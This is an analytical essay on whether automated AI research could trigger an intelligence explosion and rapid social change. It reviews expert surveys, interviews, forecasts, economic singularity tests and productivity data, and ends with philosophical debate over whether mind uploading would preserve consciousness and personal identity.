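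*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which reduces this worry, but enthusiasts within each group may still have been more likely to reply. An older problem is that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are made. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom mention this tendency in their early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the 2023 median for HLMI was 24 years away.

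### Interviews about automated AI research

Interviews reveal more about people's reasons. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

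Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. These views are compatible, since people can consider a risk serious even if they think it is unlikely.

Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Two others thought ideas were easy to produce but hard to judge. The later experiment in which AI agents wrote two conference papers, both rejected, fits these expectations, because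 the agents handled the engineering well.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Participants offered several explanations for the difference:

- Company researchers have watched AI improve from the inside and have seen earlier sceptical predictions fail.
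- Strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies.
- The companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.
- Academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks or losing funding.

All four would produce the same split, and 25 interviews are not enough to tell them apart. The financial interests of laboratory staff are a good reason to check their claims against other evidence, but academics have professional reasons to play the subject down.

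The figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor guide to expert opinion as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. They also cite two smaller studies. Owen interviewed eight researchers about which research tasks AI would take over and when, and Leibowich and colleagues asked five about bottlenecks under full automation.

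Participants also said what evidence would change their minds. One suggested watching for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported larger gains in informal polls, but such reports have proved too unreliable to show that this threshold has been reached.

### The September 2026 paper

Twenty-two researchers jointly warned in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion might be close (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom. Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că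 tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*). A joint paper shows that prominent researchers take the possibility seriously, but not how many others agree, because people who disagree don't sign.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and they focus on one that comes from better software alone. They are most confident about what has already happened, and cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. They write that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, while the best systems in 2023 completed tasks that take experts seconds. They also report failures, for example that GPT-6 cannot complete some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can.

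They consider AI "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years, and say that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They support this by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to mid-2028, when AI would complete tasks that take a person several months. Reaching that point does not require the fastest published trend. If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach about 1,700 hours, or ten working months, by mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it will reach only about six working weeks. In either case, success on test tasks may not carry over to real research.

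They say only that the explosion itself "could" happen. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. To judge whether progress would then accelerate, they use a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which estimated the return to research at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. The threshold for acceleration is 1, and the 90 percent intervals for two of the three estimates extend below it.

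Averaging the study's estimates gives a duplication parameter of 1.40 and a harder-ideas parameter of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so the progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

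A duplication parameter of 1.40 is implausibly high, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. With the same return but a parameter of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, and with 0.6 it takes about three years. Progress still accelerates, but governments would have twice as long to react. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which Chan and colleagues discuss separately:

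| Possible obstacle | How they judge the evidence |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | Would not prevent an explosion, though the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Computing power for experiments | Mixed |
| Training data | Depends on the field; internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028 |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but nobody has data on which tasks will remain |
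| Slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more | No direct evidence |

They conclude that the evidence is consistent with a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion. They give no probability and accept that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the necessary threshold. Their case for urgent preparation therefore rests on how much is at stake as well as how likely an explosion is.

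### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who answer repeated questions about AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, expects related milestones more than 20 years earlier, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, explain:

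| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026: Superhuman AI Researcher | Do AI research so well that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
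| AI Futures Project, November 2026: Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |

The middle milestone is narrower than the other two, since an AI could take over AI research while still being bad at legal work. It is also the only one directly relevant to step one.

The two forecasts also depend on different conditions. The institute's dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Someone who accepted both that figure and the median date of 2050 would see only a 40 percent chance of such agreement by 2050. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A forecaster could accept its technical argument and still predict a later date because they expect governments or laboratories to intervene.

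These differences don't explain most of the gap, because the first and third milestones both cover nearly all office work. The two groups disagree about how soon AI will be able to do that work, though the institute questioned its panel about six months earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The experts on the institute's panel also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of them gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent.

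One question put to the panel described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI compresses years of research into days and weeks. The institute first reported a 23 percent chance of this. After criticism, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose that scenario as the closest match. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower could have given the same answer if they expected some colleagues to disagree.

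The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, the single year they considered most likely, though their median dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. By August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and in November the whole group chose 2027.

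The group had moved its dates back in December 2025, partly because it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. It then reversed that change, and Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single influence on their new forecast was METR's assessment, which suggested that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. Revising a forecast in response to such evidence is reasonable, but a date that can move by several years within one year deserves little confidence.

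Other forecasters reacted to the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi says that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks many people are only now reacting to evidence that the laboratories published months ago. These forecasters' agreement with the AI Futures Project is weaker support than it looks, because an error in METR's estimate would affect all of their forecasts.

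Experts have often underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Even Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration in benchmark trends only about a 4 percent chance. This record is a good reason to expect some automation of AI research earlier than the panel's median implies. It is weaker evidence about what automated research would achieve, because experts who misjudged how soon AI would pass a test may still be right that experiments take months and chips are scarce.

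## Whether more capable AI would change society quickly

Even if AI research speeds up dramatically, most people's lives will change only if the resulting systems are useful outside AI laboratories and people adopt them. The first step of the central claim, that AI research will speed up, could therefore be true even if the second, that society will change quickly, is false.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

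Chalmers worried that AI might become ever better at programming without becoming better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar possibility by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster whether or not AI became more useful outside that research.

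Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if they keep responding to better algorithms. Suppose the feedback loops add up to 1.2, which is enough for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency also makes broad capabilities 0.3 percent less responsive to the next gain, the total for broad capabilities is only 0.9, and their percentage growth slows down even as algorithmic efficiency grows at an increasing rate.

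AI capabilities could accelerate only in narrow areas if data are scarce. An AI that speeds up a program can measure the result at once and try again, but it can't practise running a hospital thousands of times a day. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it to cover other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and software, so AI might solve famous mathematical problems while making slow progress in fields where results are harder to check.

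The split may not last, because an AI working only on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help most where data are scarce. The split is still a good reason to expect a delay between step one and step two, but nobody knows how long it would be.

### Essential work that stays slow

Broad capabilities can also raise output less than one might expect. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth is limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve. Thorstad applied their argument to research projects in which AI speeds up only some of the work. In a whole economy, workers also move from the work that has sped up to the work that is still slow.

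Suppose that an economy has 100 workers. Half make goods, half provide care, and people always want one unit of care with each unit of goods. At first, each worker produces one unit of either. AI then doubles what a goods worker can make every year but does nothing for care:

| Year | Goods per goods worker | Units of goods and of care produced | Growth over the year | Workers in care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
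| 0 | 1 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 2 | 67 | 33 percent | 67 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 20 percent | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 89 | 11 percent | 89 |
| 4 | 16 | 94 | 6 percent | 94 |
| 5 | 32 | 97 | 3 percent | 97 |

Production can never exceed 100 units of each, however good AI becomes at making goods. But it almost doubles in five years, which would be extraordinary in a real economy. The gain depends on how much of the economy AI can improve. If only ten of the 100 workers had made goods at the start, with demand in the same proportion, production could have risen by at most 11 percent.

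The limit also disappears if AI learns to provide care, or if people will accept more goods in place of care. Aghion and his co-authors also worked out conditions under which automation would make economic growth accelerate or even explode.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for this effect in American consumer spending since 1929. As the argument predicts, the goods and services whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. This shift slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Slow sectors have therefore held back growth only slightly so far, but they would hold it back more if AI made some sectors improve much faster than others.

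### Tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus, whose final paper was published in 2021, also asked which statistics would change as an economy approached a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year. In his model, companies combine labour with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is above 1, companies rely more and more on information capital, and growth keeps rising because the economy can make more of it.

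Even then, the change can take a long time to appear. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. Wages also rise explosively, although workers receive an ever smaller share of income.

Nordhaus applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
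|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Far slower since 1970 than at its peak in the 1950s | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Overall ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
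| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, but from a low level | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity gains outside information technology that official figures had missed | No broad rise | Negative |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The results are good evidence that none was under way in the mid-2010s. They are much weaker evidence about the future, because the two estimates of a century or more assume that past trends will continue at the same speed, and people who expect an intelligence explosion reject that assumption.

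Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's tests every month. It keeps productivity growth and the two shares but drops the other three tests. The lab considers substitution and unmeasured productivity too hard to track, and it thinks capital could fall relative to output in an automated economy because each machine would produce more. Nordhaus's negative result on the capital-output test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

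With several new measures added, the July 2026 edition rates 12 indicators:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of labour productivity and of total factor productivity; primary energy use; two measures of capital's contribution along whole supply chains |

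The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the lab compares each indicator with its fitted level in 2010, and one that has kept rising since then can score highly. The lab's notes describe both indicators as continuing older upward trends. Output and productivity, which come closest to measuring step two directly, show nothing unusual, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

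### How fast people and organisations adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products built on it and from their spread. People first use a new product for simple things, and organisations later change how they work to suit it. They learn how to do that largely by trying, while laws and social norms limit how fast they can change.

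*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two published in 2025, argues that many of these limits lie outside the AI system. A model's improvements to its own design do not change a hospital's procedures or secure a regulator's approval. If this is right, their objection holds even if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

Their evidence comes mainly from uses where mistakes can cause serious harm. They examined about 50 applications that predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. AlphaZero, a program that learned games by playing against itself, mastered chess in hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not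 let them practise unsafely on public roads.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may lack a good sepsis tool, but 76 percent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. They did not need their hospital to buy a system or retrain its staff.

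This is a fair reply to the claim that safety worries keep AI out of important work, but it does not show that the work has changed much. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by less than 1 percent. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could settle a country's tariffs in a single session. That may be true of a few powerful decisions, but a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still sees about as many patients as before.

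The AI Futures Project also argues that an intelligence explosion needs few adopters. AI laboratories face little regulation and already use their own newest models. Once they had superintelligence, it could help them overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that needed no more experience than they do would not need decades to learn by doing.

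The driving example shows that AI's slow learning may be temporary. It is a weaker answer to the point about outside limits, since a drug trial takes time however quickly its designers think. And an AI that is superhuman only at improving algorithms might be no better than a human lobbyist at persuading officials. This reply therefore works only if rapid growth in narrow capabilities soon extends to broad ones.

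In a 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their argument has a limit, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They think society can prepare by strengthening its defences, although they say governments have been reluctant to pay for this. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company or government with far better AI than its rivals could gain great power over them. Such an attack or shift in power could transform society before economic growth changed noticeably.

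### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Software is a good place to look for early effects because programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI tools with similar ones who had not. The number of saved changes, their measure of coding activity, was up 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

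Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI does not replace. They estimate a very low elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, 0.25. If the two start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26 percent. Human review at Anthropic was a similar bottleneck.

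The elasticity describes how people worked with the tools they had, and it could rise if agents learned to test and release software themselves. Releases are also an imperfect measure because some contain more improvements than others. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But these problems would have to be very large to explain why coding activity rose six times as much as releases.

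In other industries, most executives have noticed little effect from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Their forecasts may be wrong, and most of the past three years came before AI agents were widely useful.

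Even estimates of past productivity growth across the American economy differ. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice its average over the past decade. He thinks companies have finished much of the early investment in AI and are starting to benefit, though he wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an estimate of 1.9 percent, just below the long-run average.

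Even the higher figure would not prove that AI was responsible. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that output per hour also rises when companies cut surplus hours left over from a downturn. Hours worked have grown more slowly than before the pandemic, while output has grown at about its earlier pace. Capital has also grown more slowly, although companies replacing workers with AI would need more of it.

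The most optimistic current estimate of productivity growth, 2.7 percent a year, is very far from an economic singularity. At that rate productivity doubles in 26 years, whereas at Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent, output doubles in less than four. Experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people value chatbots at much more than AI companies earn from them, so official statistics may miss some of the benefit. But benefits people enjoy at home are different from the faster production that an economic singularity requires.

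Economists can accept all of this and still expect rapid change later. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warning that AI could bring a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Brynjolfsson and Cunningham helped organise the statement. Less than two weeks earlier, the lab's tracker had shown no decisive sign of such a transformation. The warning and the tracker's results are consistent because the statement concerns much more powerful AI than companies use today.

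### AI companies' own revenue

Even if the wider economy changes slowly, AI research may still have enough money for chips. In Davidson and colleagues' model, higher economic output pays for more research. A single AI company's growing revenue can also pay for more research, even while national productivity barely moves. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening.

Revenue at AI companies has grown roughly threefold a year. But outside investors, rather than customers, fund most of the companies' spending, so the loop depends heavily on investors' expectations. Investors can pay for chips years before revenue from customers could, but they can also stop if the expected revenue does not arrive.

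Rapid growth in AI revenue cannot stay separate from the rest of the economy for long. If a company earned $50 billion a year and tripled its revenue annually, it would have to earn about $4 trillion a year after four years, far more than any company earns now. Customers in many industries would have to find AI extremely useful to pay that much. Revenue from programmers and other early users could finance several years of rapid AI progress without much wider change, but after that, further rapid progress would begin to depend on wider change.

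Public opposition can also interrupt the loop earlier. Local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce the revenue that pays for the next ones.

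## Philosophical objections to mind uploading

Slow adoption would postpone mind uploading, but some philosophers have doubts about it that would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. For Kurzweil's prediction to come true as he hopes, a computer must do what a person's brain does, the result must be conscious, and it must be the same person. A machine could behave exactly like someone without being conscious, and a conscious copy could still be a different person.

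### Ways of uploading a mind

Chalmers describes three main methods of mind uploading. In one, destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and record its neurons and their connections layer by layer. They then load the record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. Many people expect this method to become feasible first.

In gradual uploading, the person keeps a working brain throughout. A tiny robot attaches to one neuron, learns to simulate it and then takes its place, perhaps sending the computation by radio to an outside computer. The process repeats until no biological neurons remain.

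Non-destructive uploading leaves the original brain intact. It might use a scanner similar to today's brain-imaging machines but fine enough to record individual neurons and their connections. In 2010 Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon.

He also considers uploading people after their deaths, either from a frozen brain or from records such as scans, videos and writings. People can already pay to have their brains preserved and leave instructions for later, so whether an upload would be the same person is a practical question for them.

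### Reproducing what a brain does

Chalmers assumes that engineers can build a functional isomorph of a brain, a system in which every relevant part of the brain has a counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If some part of the brain works in a way that no computer can calculate, no program will be a functional isomorph.

Some people dismiss that possibility by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which is roughly the claim that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure for calculating something. Pigliucci (2013) objects that the thesis does not prove that the mind is a kind of computation. He is right, because the thesis does not imply that everything a physical object does is such a procedure. But his objection only defeats a bad argument that the mind is a computation, and gives no reason to think that the brain does anything a computer can't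 calculate.

Greenfield argued that uploading would be very difficult because neurons keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers answers that a simulation would have to include this adaptation and the chemistry behind it, which means more work but not a different kind of work. Another contributor to the symposium on his paper, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replies that an upload only has to behave as the person might have behaved, within the range of the brain's ordinary random fluctuations. Whether engineers could achieve that is a question for neuroscience.

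### Whether an upload would be conscious

Biological theorists of consciousness, such as Searle, hold that only living things can be conscious, while functionalists hold that any system with the right causal organisation can be. Pigliucci holds a version of the biological view called *biological naturalism*. A critic's blog post, *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), describes it as the view that the brain is a machine that obeys the laws of physics, but that something still unknown in its biology produces consciousness.

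Pigliucci's main argument is that a simulation of a process is not the process. A computer model of photosynthesis can represent every step and still make no sugar. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, Searle had already made the same point about digestion in 1990, and others have argued that simulated water is not wet and simulated fire is not hot.

Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, while being a computer depends only on how its parts affect one another. The photosynthesis example therefore cannot settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Chalmers tries to show that it is more like computing with a thought experiment about gradual uploading:

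1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a silicon part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before and still claims to be conscious.
3. The surgeon repeats this until the whole brain is silicon.
4. Along the way, consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.

If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or an even smaller part, would turn a fully conscious person into an unconscious one. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely. If it faded, someone halfway through might see only in black and white but still describe a sunset as red and apparently believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would stay.

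Critics challenge the assumption in the first step, that a silicon part could do everything a neuron does. In *Mind uploading* (2014), a chapter on Chalmers's claims, Pigliucci writes that neurons have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals, and that nobody knows whether silicon ones could function as well (quoted in John Danaher's article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). Danaher shares this doubt. If engineers copy everything in the brain, they have built another biological brain, and if they leave something out, it may be what matters. Doctors can check from the outside that an artificial heart does its job, but nobody can check for consciousness that way.

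This doubt about whether the experiment could ever happen is fair, but it doesn't help the photosynthesis argument, which is meant to apply even to a perfect simulation. Someone who grants that the silicon parts work perfectly, and still denies that the final system is conscious, has to accept that consciousness either vanishes suddenly or fades unnoticed. Chalmers concedes that both are logically possible. Asking the person wouldn't settle the question, because the experiment guarantees the same answers whether or not consciousness remains. Chalmers expects that people would stop doubting once their friends had gone through partial uploading and seemed normal, but that wouldn't show that their friends were still conscious.

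Chalmers also argues that nobody knows how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and he sees no difference in principle between them. A biological theorist can reply that we have at least one example of conscious neurons and none of conscious silicon. But to make this an argument against uploads, the theorist would have to say which feature of living tissue is necessary for consciousness. Saad observes in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that it is not even clear what kind of link between biology and consciousness would matter.

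The philosopher Wang Huaping holds that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in a particular physical system, and that copying an abstract structure cannot transfer it to another system. Wang concludes that uploading is pointless if the upload is unconscious, and that a conscious upload's consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". The second half of this dilemma is a claim about identity, and it would need a defence even if Wang were wrong about consciousness.

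### The original beside the copy

Suppose you have a twin who is identical to you down to the last molecule. The twin's brain has the same organisation as yours, so on Chalmers's view the twin has the same kind of experiences. But if someone kills you and spares the twin, you die. Having the same organisation as you therefore does not make the twin the same person, even if it is enough to make the twin conscious.

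Suppose technicians upload a man called Dave without harming his brain. Chalmers calls the man who gets up from the scanner BioDave and the upload DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. Pigliucci concludes that destructive uploading is suicide. Danaher notes in his article for IEET that Chalmers had already stated this argument, and that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading, which Chalmers thought had the best chance of preserving identity.

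One reply is that Dave survives as whoever most closely continues him, which is BioDave if the brain survives and DigiDave if it does not. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happens to a different body, perhaps in another room.

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson imagines technicians loading the same scan into two computers. Each upload has as good a claim as the other to be the original person, but they cannot both be that person, because one thing cannot be two things. Some philosophers answer that a person survives only if there is no branching. Taken strictly, this rule implies that a scan could kill you without harming your body. If Martians secretly scanned your brain and ran a copy while you were speaking, you would cease to exist mid-sentence, and someone with your body and false memories of your life would finish the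 sentence. Exempting people whose bodies survive would avoid this result, but Olson asks why the body should matter if people can survive uploading without one.

Olson also asks how anyone could make a mere copy. In his example, a British society wants a replica of the philosopher Wittgenstein to answer questions about his work, and an Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself. Both have the same scan of his brain and would have to do the same thing with it. If uploading preserves the person, there is no difference between restoring Wittgenstein and creating somebody just like him.

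Carboncopies objects that such arguments favour the survivor with the original body, BioDave, even though the upload, DigiDave, would be equally sure of being the person who agreed to the procedure. Both would feel certain regardless of who was right, so neither's opinion should count for more. This supports treating the two equally, which is close to what Derek Parfit proposed in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

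Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and placing each half in a new body. Neither of the resulting people is identical to the original, but both are related to the original in the way that ordinarily makes us care about our own future. Parfit claimed that this relation, rather than identity, is what matters. If so, Dave may have what he wanted from survival in both BioDave, the biological person who remains after uploading, and DigiDave, the upload, although he is identical to neither. Chalmers considers this the best reply for someone who is optimistic about uploading, though it doesn't settle which of the two would own Dave's property.

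Parfit's answer is attractive because it avoids the contradiction without an arbitrary rule. But many people want a yes or no answer to whether they will wake up in the computer, and Parfit instead offers them a reason to care about the person who does. Chalmers describes a "deflationary" view on which there is no deeper fact about whether someone survives, even in ordinary life. On that view, uploading is not much worse than waking up in the morning, because no deep self survives sleep either.

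### Replacing Dave one percent at a time

In Chalmers's gradual case, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon that does the same job, and after 100 months none of the original brain is left. If Dave survives each month, he survives all 100, because identity carries over from each stage to the next. Anyone who denies this seems forced to say that one particular month's replacement killed him or, if the steps were small enough, that replacing a single neuron did.

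The argument has the form of an old puzzle, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing every grain leaves none. A critic can say that Dave survives each operation to a slightly smaller degree, and so dies gradually without any single operation killing him. Chalmers answers that our bodies also replace the matter in our brains over the years, and we do not think this slowly kills us. The comparison is imperfect because the body replaces old matter with the same kind of matter, and does so without outside intervention.

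He then speeds the process up from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If none of these changes matters, perhaps an instant replacement would preserve Dave too. That last step is the weakest, because an instant replacement has no intermediate stages. Most people say that a ship survives if shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but a new ship built all at once to the same plan is a different ship.

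What philosophers conclude depends on what they think survival requires. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 percent favoured a psychological view, 17 percent a biological view and 12 percent a "further-fact" view, on which someone could know all the physical and mental facts and still not know whether Dave had survived. The survey did not ask about uploading, but it did ask about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter:

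| What survival requires | BioDave and DigiDave | Gradual uploading | Teletransporter: survival / death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view: the right continuity of memories and other mental states | Both continue Dave, so a rule against branching or Parfit's answer is needed | Dave survives, if the upload is conscious | 67 / 22 percent |
| Biological view: the same living brain or organism | BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy | Dave does not survive as a computer, though the moment of death may be unclear | 12 / 70 percent |
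| Further-fact view: something the other facts leave open | The known facts do not settle it | Uncertain, but Chalmers thinks that unbroken consciousness is very likely enough | 33 / 47 percent |

Biological theorists would probably be even more pessimistic about uploading than these answers suggest, because the teletransporter at least produces a living body.

Schneider and Corabi (2012), in *Metaphysics of Uploading*, doubt that anyone could survive either method. In Chalmers's summary, they argue that destructive uploading could take a person from Australia to the United States without passing through anywhere in between, and that objects do not move that way. Chalmers offers Yale University as a counterexample. Yale moved from one Connecticut town to another, and if an official decree accomplished the move, the university changed places instantly. This shows that some things can move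 without passing through the places in between, but people can move a university by decree, and not a dog, because a university is partly a legal arrangement.

Schneider and Corabi also find a jump in gradual uploading, at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the upload comes into being. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because a complete working system exists throughout, at first wholly biological, then 99 percent biological, then 98 percent. Schneider and Corabi also argue that if gradual uploading kept consciousness continuous, technicians could continue the same consciousness in two places. This would be difficult, because each new part has to work together with the brain that remains. A backup that has no effect on the brain is not part of the person being uploaded, and two sets of parts that jointly control the brain are best regarded as one system. If the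 process did produce two separate uploads, Chalmers would treat the case like Parfit's divided brain.

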